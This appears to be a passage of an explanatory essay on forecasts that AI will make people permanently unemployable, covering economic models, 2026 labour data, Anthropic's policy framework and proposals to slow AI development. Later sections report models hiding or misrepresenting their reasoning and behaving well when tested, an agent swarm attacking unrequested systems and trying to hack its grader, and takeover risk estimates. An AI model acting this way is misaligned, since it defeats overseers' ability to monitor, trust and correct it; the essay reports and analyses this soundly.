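Restrepo explains why AI eventually does every kind of what he calls bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to grow for the economy to keep growing. If only people did some of this work, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold the whole economy back. People and AI therefore don't divide this work according to what each is comparatively best at. Similarly, in trade between two countries, a very large country may make both goods, and its costs then set the prices. People might keep other work that isn't a bottleneck, perhaps including hospitality and the arts. But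 they would earn less than it would cost to do the work with computers, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

In this model, people's share of total income falls towards zero because their contribution stays fixed while computing power grows. This could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can do about 10^21, only as many as 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year since then and continues to do so, it will match the brains of eight billion people between about 2035 and 2040. AI may need much less computation than a brain for many jobs, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic. If it doesn't, the limited supply of chips could protect office workers for years, as the limited supply of robots protects builders.

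Korinek and Suh concentrate on how wages get there. In their model automation makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but also leaves people competing for fewer tasks, which lowers them. Building more machines and factories helps workers, because the tasks that only people can do become the scarce part of production. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. The two economists simulated four versions of it:

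| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly and then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all of them | They collapse and start to recover around year 9 |

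The early stage of Lin's forecast looks most like the last scenario, since AI would quickly take over mental work while much physical work remained. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, workers recover because some tasks can never be automated, but Lin expects no recovery because robots would eventually do the remaining work. So "permanently" is right only if machines can eventually do every task.

Rising wages in the meantime wouldn't prove Lin wrong. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has a lot of machinery and can't easily substitute one task for another. Total wages climb faster and faster until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 percent.

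With the paper's settings, which are only illustrative, a collapse in the simulations lowers the wage from about 1.40 to 0.5, a fall of 64 percent, rather than to zero. For someone earning $60,000 a year, that would mean about $21,000. That is a low income in a rich country but a good one in a poor country, so the same collapse might make people unemployable in Lin's sense in some places and not in others.

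Restrepo's conclusion sounds much more optimistic. He proves that total wages after AGI will be at least as high as before it, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If some workers cut themselves off from AI and kept producing things the old way, they would make as much as they used to. So if they choose to stay in the AI economy, and markets are competitive, they must earn at least that much there.

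The two papers seem to contradict each other because they compare the future with different pasts. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power. Korinek and Suh's model gives a similar result for that comparison, because the wage is 0.5 both when machines do nothing and when they do everything. Today's wages are higher because machines are plentiful and people to do the remaining tasks are scarce, a scarcity that full automation would end. Workers who cut themselves off would keep today's wages only if they could take today's machines with them, and most of those machines belong to someone else.

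Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also doubt Restrepo's reassurance. They point out that going from today's partial automation to full automation might not help workers, and that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that full automation will come soon, because many tasks still cost far more with AI than with a person. One of their examples is ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI scored 16 percent in 2025 and people averaged 62 percent, but later models have scored far higher.

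Wages could also recover after full automation if AI made the economy more productive in other ways. In Korinek and Suh's model, overall productivity would have to rise 2.8-fold to bring the wage from 0.5 back to 1.40. AI that did the work of all the world's scientists might achieve that. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, investment eventually stops paying off and the wage settles at just 0.14. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. I expect that to be easier for energy, since robots can make solar panels but can't make more land in central Tokyo.

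### Work that people want from people

Some customers will pay for a human even when a machine does the job better, as chess fans do. Thompson and colleagues use athletes as their example of work that no amount of computing power can replace, because spectators pay to see the human struggle.

Restrepo thinks people overestimate how often they would insist on a human worker. He argues that if an AI doctor were far better than any human one, almost nobody would keep a sick child away from it because it lacked "the human touch". Therapy is a harder case because some patients may care that the listener has suffered too, but he expects a good enough AI to win them over.

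Even a small preference for human workers could support a lot of jobs in a rich economy. Suppose the economy grows tenfold and people spend 10 percent of their income on services they insist on getting from other people. If all of that money went to the workers, human wages would add up to as much as the whole economy produces now, which is more than workers earn today. This seems to me the best argument against Lin's claim. It depends on how far the preference survives once people have grown up with AI and on how widely the money spreads, and nobody knows either. A waiter can serve only one room at a time, so restaurants would spread the money among many more workers than sport, which makes a few people very rich because millions can watch the same athlete.

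Laws can also keep work for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for humans "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. But the jobs in their examples employ a tiny share of all workers, so governments would have to protect many more occupations. They would also have to write the laws carefully, because a hospital could satisfy a rule that a human doctor must sign every diagnosis by employing one doctor to sign a thousand a day. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can bring workers large gains, but the economy gives up a growing fraction of its output.

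### Who decides, and who owns the machines?

Werdmuller objects that AI doesn't take anyone's job, because replacing a worker to save money is "an entirely human decision". He expects AI to remove some jobs, change others and create new ones, much as spreadsheets did.

He is right about who is responsible, and employers do sometimes keep people they could replace, but competition makes this harder over time. If one bakery pays $20 an hour for work that a machine does for $1, and the bakery next door uses the machine, the first has to charge more for its bread. It survives only if enough customers care who baked the bread. A single employer often can't choose differently, but a government can change the decision for every bakery at once.

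Cost can also protect human jobs. Restrepo writes that much of today's work "may never be automated". Fortune (2026) puts his argument more strongly, saying that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace. The prospect is less comforting than it sounds, because in his model companies leave this work to people when people do it for less than the computing power would cost.

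People who own enough machines, or shares in companies that own them, don't need a job. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the yearly return on capital after depreciation rises from about 6 percent to 40 percent once machines can do everything. Savings of $50,000 would then bring in $20,000 a year instead of $3,000. Actual returns probably wouldn't rise that far, but some increase is plausible, and some people who became unemployable could then live on their investments rather than rely on the state as Lin expects.

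Most people in the world have far less than $50,000. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the proceeds, which would give these people an income without a wage. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could become too powerful for anyone to make them share.

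## Do labour market data show this beginning, and what is being prepared?

In 2026 the United States still had plenty of jobs, but young people were finding it harder to get the office jobs that AI does best. AI is probably part of the reason, though economists disagree about how large a part.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect from AI on the US labour market yet. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades. If AI is already reducing employment, the evidence has to come from data on smaller groups of workers.

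### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could in theory take on or speed up. They then compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

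Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of jobs, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

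This doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19 percent of young people's jobs, because young people who switch from exposed jobs to other jobs also widen the gap. If each group starts with 100 young workers and ten switch out of exposed jobs, the groups end up with 90 and 110, a gap of 18 percent, and everyone still has a job. Something like this may have happened, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent. But employment grew in every older age group, so young workers are doing worse than older ones.

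The losses are mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help them work, employment is flat or rising. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI is good at applying knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also have knowledge from practice, which is harder for AI to copy.

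The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations, and national surveys show a smaller gap. The gap also shrinks when the economists account for education, and some of it began before ChatGPT. They present their results as early warnings, not as an estimate of what AI has caused.

### Slower hiring, not more layoffs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and the campaign group RAISE US, which extended the 2005–2019 trend in US white-collar employment to the present. The trend predicts about 33.4 million jobs, but the actual number is about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. The researchers concluded that the gap came from companies not hiring people, rather than from layoffs.

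The number depends heavily on the trend line. The gap would disappear if the trend line assumed that white-collar employment would grow about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019, and growth could easily slow that much for reasons unrelated to AI, such as more people retiring. It is harder to dismiss the finding that white-collar employment has actually fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

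The study also found that the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but had barely changed across the broader economy. Advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, though, because AI may lead employers to post more jobs that they don't intend to fill.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, also finds a problem with hiring. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't leaving or losing jobs any faster.

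Unemployment can rise this way without a single extra layoff. In a stable labour market, the unemployment rate is roughly:

unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

Here s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find a job. If s is 1 percent and f is 25 percent, the unemployment rate is 3.8 percent. If f falls to 20 percent and s stays the same, the unemployment rate rises to 4.8 percent.

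Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found in *Aggregate or Structural?* that workers less exposed to AI account for about half of the overall decline in job finding since mid-2023. Job finding fell most steeply among people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations, but this group is too small to explain the total decline. Borovičková and Macaluso call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor, which seems a fair description of the evidence as a whole.

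### Recent graduates

Two studies of recent American graduates seem to disagree. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the graduates most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either earlier summers or other groups, even when counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

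Both can be right, because an engineering graduate who takes a café job earns less but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also looked mainly at graduates as a whole, and used a national household survey with too few young people in exposed occupations to detect small changes.

### Why it is hard to single out AI

ChatGPT's effect on jobs is hard to isolate because ChatGPT came out while the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates steeply, in 2022 and 2023, and many companies were ending a hiring spree that had begun during the pandemic. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) points out that young people's job prospects began to worsen before ChatGPT was widely available. Fortune (2026) reported in June that economists at Google also blamed interest rates for the payroll results.

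Higher interest rates could produce much the same pattern as AI. A software company may spend money for years before a new product earns any, so it cuts such projects when borrowing is expensive. Not hiring a graduate is also easier than firing an experienced engineer, so the number of young programmers falls with few layoffs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving out technology firms and computer occupations, and by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The gap remained, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. The end of the pandemic boom doesn't explain the gap well either, because by November 2022 the exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others.

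Education is harder to account for. Workers in jobs exposed to AI are more likely to be graduates, so if the graduate job market were weak for some other reason, AI would appear to be the cause. Adjusting for education helps to rule this out, but AI may hurt graduates because it does the kind of work they trained for. In that case, the adjustment removes some of the effect economists are trying to measure.

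An experiment would show how AI affects jobs, but nobody can randomly assign AI to half the country's employers. Economists can compare companies that adopt AI with companies that don't, but the two groups probably differed beforehand. For example, a growing company might buy AI and hire people at the same time, which would make AI appear to increase employment.

### Which part of Lin's sequence do the data fit?

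Lin expects AI to take people's current jobs and then the jobs they move to, until nobody will pay them to work. The data fit at most the very beginning of this. AI may have closed some office jobs to young people, some of whom have taken worse-paid work elsewhere. But most people in exposed occupations still have their jobs, and none of these studies suggests that AI has begun to take the jobs people move to.

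If people were becoming permanently unemployable, long-term unemployment (six months or more) should be rising. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025. The long-term unemployed do make up a larger share of all unemployed people than before the pandemic in most age and education groups, but a slow labour market can cause that without anyone becoming unemployable.

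We can also learn very little about broadly superhuman AI from these data, because they record what employers did with much weaker models. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030. Almost all the difference between them comes after 2027, so even the most extreme is consistent with the quiet labour market of 2026. A better early sign that Lin is right would be experienced office workers starting to have the same trouble as young ones. After that, robots would have to start taking the jobs that former office workers had moved to.

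### What the 68 percent figure measures

凤凰网 claims, based on an Anthropic study it does not name, that 68 percent of observed Claude use involves tasks AI could in theory do alone. The number probably comes from *Labor market impacts of AI*, a 2026 study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. They matched conversations with Claude to a list of each occupation's tasks, and then to ratings of those tasks by Eloundou and colleagues, which the payroll study also uses. A task gets the top rating if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, without extra software.

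So "alone" appears to mean without other software, not without a person. If Claude cuts the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract from two hours to one, that task would get the top rating, but somebody still has to pay the lawyer for the remaining hour.

The figure is also a share of what people use Claude for, not of all work, so it can't show how many jobs AI could take. People bring Claude the tasks that suit it. If everyone used Claude for one hour of a 40-hour week, and only for tasks with the top rating, the figure would be 100 percent even though AI was involved in a fortieth of their work.

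### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

The projection Mark mentions, of nearly 20 percent unemployment among cognitive workers, comes from the working paper by Korinek and colleagues, which Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026. It does not come from Anthropic's policy framework, which Mark describes just before giving the number and which was published three months before the paper.

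Cognitive workers here are managers, professionals, and sales and office staff. In the model, AI takes over some of their tasks, and those who lose their jobs look for work in other occupations, such as construction. A software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, for example, so unemployment rises. The table shows the results for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
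| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
| Cognitive workers' wages compared with no AI | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
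| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |

Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities, so the 17.9 percent isn't a forecast. Unemployment among cognitive workers is even higher, at 24 percent, if employers are very slow to adjust wages. If wages adjust freely, it is only 2.6 percent, but these workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. So a low unemployment rate wouldn't prove that office workers were doing well.

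The extreme scenario is closer to Lin's forecast than it looks. It assumes that by 2030 AI can help with roughly five-sixths of cognitive work, and that people will use it for 60 percent of what it can do. Lin expects AI to be able to do nearly all cognitive work about two years earlier, but thinks mass unemployment will take longer.

Lin and the paper differ more on what happens to everyone else. In the paper's extreme scenario, builders and electricians do very well because the economy is booming and AI can't do their jobs. Lin expects robots to take those jobs eventually. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason their scenarios stop at 2030. McCrory, who also worked on the paper, stresses in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that people can influence which scenario comes true. Lin, by contrast, calls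 permanent unemployability the most predictable effect of AI.

### What Anthropic proposes

Anthropic (2026) published its *Economic Policy Framework* in June, which Brookings describes as the first from a leading AI developer. The framework proposes different policies for three levels of US unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for all Americans, possibly including shares in AI companies; wage insurance; training grants; tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles |
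| About 10 percent | Unemployment insurance that lasts longer automatically when unemployment is high; monthly payments to people who have used it up or can't find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Income support that lasts for years; new taxes, perhaps on capital gains, consumption or the use of AI; perhaps a basic income or a public fund that owns part of the AI industry |

Wage insurance temporarily pays people part of the difference when they lose a job and take a lower-paid one. If it covered half the loss, a programmer who went from $90,000 a year to $50,000 would get an extra $20,000 a year. American evidence suggests that wage insurance gets people back to work and pays for itself, but studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

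This would help people during the stage of Lin's sequence when they move to another occupation, but it would do nothing for someone who is permanently unemployable, because there would be no new wage to top up. Anthropic warns that some measures for a temporary shock could do harm if the job losses were permanent, because those measures tie people's income to having a job.

A basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would suit the future Lin forecasts much better. Anthropic mentions it as a possibility but says it isn't ready to recommend any specific policy for that situation. Its recommendations cover AI that existed in June 2026 or would arrive within about a year, which is before Lin's date. So the company has a fairly detailed plan for a bad recession but only a list of ideas for the future Lin considers very likely.

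Even the extreme scenario might not trigger those ideas, because the framework doesn't specify which peak it means. The scenario's overall unemployment rate of 11.9 percent is higher than in the worst year after the 2008 financial crisis (just under 10 percent) but much lower than during the Great Depression (about 25 percent).

Some people would rather fund jobs than pay people not to work. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to use the gains from AI to create work in caregiving, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. He argues that workers can refuse bad offers when employers compete for them. Anthropic also suggests public spending on this kind of work. Such spending could keep many people employed for a long time, but if machines eventually did the work better, governments would be paying people to provide a worse service.

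### Who would pay?

The United States could probably afford to support people who lost their jobs. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would replace cognitive workers' lost income and leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent better off. That is about what the country spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, and no government has ever spent that much in response to a new technology.

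Taxes would have to change, because governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. Suppose a government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of capital income. With today's split between the two, it collects 24 percent of national income. In the extreme scenario, wages are a smaller share, and it collects 22 percent. Total revenue still rises by about a fifth because the economy is much larger. But if wages disappeared, the economy would have to be 60 percent larger to bring in as much tax as before.

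Most countries would have a much worse problem. Lin expects nearly everyone on Earth to depend on the state, but the profits from AI would go mainly to companies in a few countries. The government of Bangladesh can't tax what an American company earns in America, and its own taxpayers would have lost their wages. Anthropic notes that only 52 percent of the world's people have any social protection today.

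Rich countries could share the money, and if AI made them many times richer, even a small fraction of their income would help poor countries a great deal. But they currently give well under 1 percent of their income in foreign aid. People in poor countries would depend on the generosity of foreign voters who no longer needed anything they made and who could end the aid after any election.

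## Why does Lin want AI research cut to a quarter of its pace?

Living on money from the state is safe only if people still control the state. Lin thinks AI might end up in control instead, and wants AI companies to slow down so they have time to prevent it.

### How likely does Lin think it is that people lose control?

Lin put the chance that AI eventually removes humanity from the equation at around 20 percent, according to the Free Press Journal. That phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase and may not be Lin's wording. It could mean that AI kills people, but the summary at the top of the article uses "sidelines humanity" for the same figure, which means that people are alive but have no influence. The summary's version fits Lin's other remarks better, since Lin doesn't consider extinction particularly likely.

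Wilkins also quotes Lin as saying there is "less than a 50 percent chance of AI taking over". The two numbers are compatible. If AI has sidelined humanity, it has taken over, so by Lin's answers the chance of a takeover is at least 20 percent but less than 50. Lin may have meant the same outcome both times and given a vaguer number once. Or Lin may think there is, say, a 40 percent chance that AI systems end up in charge, but that in half of those cases they would still pay attention to what people want.

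Lin's comparison with *WALL-E* helps explain why even a comfortable takeover would be risky. In the film, people live comfortably on a spaceship until the captain decides to go home and the autopilot refuses. The captain wins by switching it off. After a real takeover, people might have no way to switch the AI systems off, and they would stay comfortable only as long as the systems kept looking after them.

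Permanent unemployment alone wouldn't put AI in control, because people without jobs can still vote. But they would have less power, since governments and companies would no longer need their work.

Two of Lin's colleagues had given starker warnings in September 2026. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September in a post on X that drew 169 million views. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Coxon describes three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic and writes, "Neither company is acting responsibly." *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) reports that several current employees publicly agreed with Coxon's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Even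 if Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only six weeks, almost all of the three years of research would have been at OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, saw a greater than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds that he considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards.

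Hubinger seems more worried than Lin about extinction. His figure covers only everyone dying within the next ten years, yet it is more than half of Lin's figure for humanity losing its place in any way at any time. But if he meant 10 percent *unless* safeguards improve, and Lin's 20 percent already allows for some improvement, their estimates may be similar. Coxon's "could" is compatible with almost any probability. Paul Christiano is probably more worried than Lin too, because his roughly 10 percent chance of a takeover covers a single year.

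### Would more time make AI safer?

Lin argues that competition pushes companies to ship models so quickly that they have too little time for safety testing. Suppose a thorough set of tests takes four months, and competitors release a better model every two. A company that finishes its tests before each launch will be two models behind, so it will be tempted to stop after a month. If everyone worked at a quarter of the pace, a better model would come out every eight months, and every company could finish its tests and still keep up.

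Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could have done little with the extra time because models couldn't yet deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from.

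However, longer testing only helps if the tests work. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources inside and outside the two companies, who described unreleased models that are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of rule-breaking, but some of the newest models hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it. If a model behaves well whenever it notices a test, four months of testing may find no more problems than one month would. Researchers would have to use the extra time to invent better tests, and nobody knows how long that will take.

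Some of Mills's sources think companies should stop training new models. Another proposal, keeping the strongest models inside the companies, would do little for Lin's purpose, because an unreleased model can still help to build the next one. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The sources are anonymous, and people who take their worries to a reporter are probably more worried than the average employee. But Hubinger wrote much the same thing under his own name in September: "The speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe."

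### What would a quarter of the pace do?

The effect on Lin's date depends on how much of AI's progress comes from research. The rest comes from growth in computing power, which might continue even if research slowed down. If *r* is the share of progress that comes from research, cutting research to a quarter of its pace changes Lin's 1.3 years to:

time = 1.3 / (1 − 0.75*r*)

| Share of progress from research | Time until broadly superhuman AI | Date |
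|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1.6 years | June 2028 |
| 50 percent | 2.1 years | December 2028 |
| 75 percent | 3.0 years | November 2029 |
| 100 percent | 5.2 years | January 2032 |

The last two rows are probably the most realistic. Cotra estimates that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, which would mean that research used to supply between 50 and 100 percent of it. METR's study suggests that faster research has since doubled the pace at Anthropic. If both are right, research now supplies between 75 and 100 percent of progress, and Lin's proposal would delay broadly superhuman AI by between 1.7 and 3.9 years.

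The Free Press Journal reports that Lin wants research cut to a quarter of its *current* rate. Taken literally, that could mean a much longer delay, because Lin's 1.3 years may assume that research will keep getting faster. If progress over that period would have averaged twice today's pace, the remaining work would take 2.6 years at today's pace and 10.4 years at a quarter of it.

On the other hand, companies could make up some of the lost time later. If they kept buying chips during the slowdown, they would have far more when they returned to full speed, and progress might then be faster than it is now. A slowdown that also limited chips would avoid this problem.

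### Dario Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

Lin's employer also wants to slow down, though by much less. In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for what he calls pacing the frontier. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident that alarmed him, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them.

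The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
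3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. If the critical level is Lin's broadly superhuman AI and Lin's date is right, gaining one to two years would mean cutting the overall pace of progress to between 39 and 57 percent of what it would otherwise be. Amodei's hopes are therefore closer to Lin's proposal than the word "pacing" might suggest.

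His concrete measures are much milder. They come from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, two weeks after Lin's interview. Amodei proposes a law that would make companies assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. For the speed limit, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.

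Anthropic is taking two smaller steps, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It will try a 14-day version of the wait for each model that "advances the frontier", and it delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy it, and to improve its alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

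*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would achieve. The next table compares these estimates with the calculation above for Lin's proposal.

| Measure | What it delays | Median or calculated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one pre-training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
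| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | TED-AI | About 4 weeks |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before doing so | TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Cut research to a quarter | Broadly superhuman AI | 1.7 to 3.9 years |

The six-week delay achieves so little because research continues in the meantime, so the training run should start with better methods. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days does more because it slows every round of the feedback loop. These estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The estimate for the waiting period generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even if the true delays were twice as long, Amodei's measures would add months rather than years to Lin's timeline.

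It is also unclear how much Anthropic gives up by delaying for six weeks. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether the company had just finished pre-training some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that somebody inside the company would probably expose such a public statement if it were false. Amodei could be telling the truth about the delay even if it came at a convenient time. According to the same discussion, Anthropic made a bigger sacrifice by moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to working on alignment and safety.

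### The AI Futures Project's case for a pause

Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed companies could do so safely.

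The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Making the risk from superintelligent AI very small will take many years of slower progress, because nobody is close to knowing how to align it.
2. The United States is ahead of China by much less than that.
3. So the United States can't make the risk very small by slowing down alone, and needs an agreement with China.

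A pause would show China that the United States was serious, and negotiators would use the time to seek a deal in which both countries slowed down. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would start again but go as slowly as they could without losing.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies adopted Lin's proposal and slowed to a quarter of their current pace, while Chinese companies continued at the full American pace, China would catch up in 8 to 16 months. It would build broadly superhuman AI 1.8 to 2.3 years after the slowdown began, while the Americans would take 5.2 years. So even a drastic American slowdown would postpone superhuman AI by at most the length of the American lead.

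This assumes that China would keep up its pace without American help, but it might not. Chinese companies have learned partly through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. American companies have also made distillation harder, and governments can restrict chip sales. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that such measures, together with the existing lead, leave room for reasonable precautions. But the measures might only extend a 12-month lead to 24 months, and Lifland thinks alignment needs many years.

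Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about the first premise. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small", and he relies mostly on measures within the United States. Lifland doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Neither can prove he is right. According to Mills, some people inside the companies think they can fix the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others aren't convinced. This uncertainty favours going slower, at least if China does too, because companies can speed up again if alignment turns out to be easy but can't undo a takeover.

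Others doubt that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei believes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would give China military domination, since wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals and allies. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control its own AI if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these. This is a good objection to racing for a small lead, but it is less reassuring if AI speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become very large.

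The two governments are at least talking, and Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far from an agreement to slow down, but it would be useful if the two countries ever had to discuss whether each was keeping to such an agreement.

### Wouldn't one company's restraint just help its rivals?

A company that slowed down alone would soon fall behind. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI and cut its pace to a quarter, OpenAI would catch up in four months. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports Anthropic's own argument that a pause by a single company "would change who the front-runner is" but wouldn't lead to the wider public deliberation that is missing.

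RogerDearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with rough numbers, in which AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly but only 60 percent if someone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of building it first, the overall chance is 70 percent, and it falls to 60 percent if Anthropic drops out.

But the conclusion depends on how the other companies react. They might take more care if they felt less pressure once Anthropic had left the race. If this raised their chance of success from 60 to 70 percent, Anthropic's departure would do no harm, and a larger increase would leave the world better off. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes Anthropic for encouraging other companies to race towards superintelligence by racing itself. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic could still set an example of good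 safety practice from second place, though a less powerful one.

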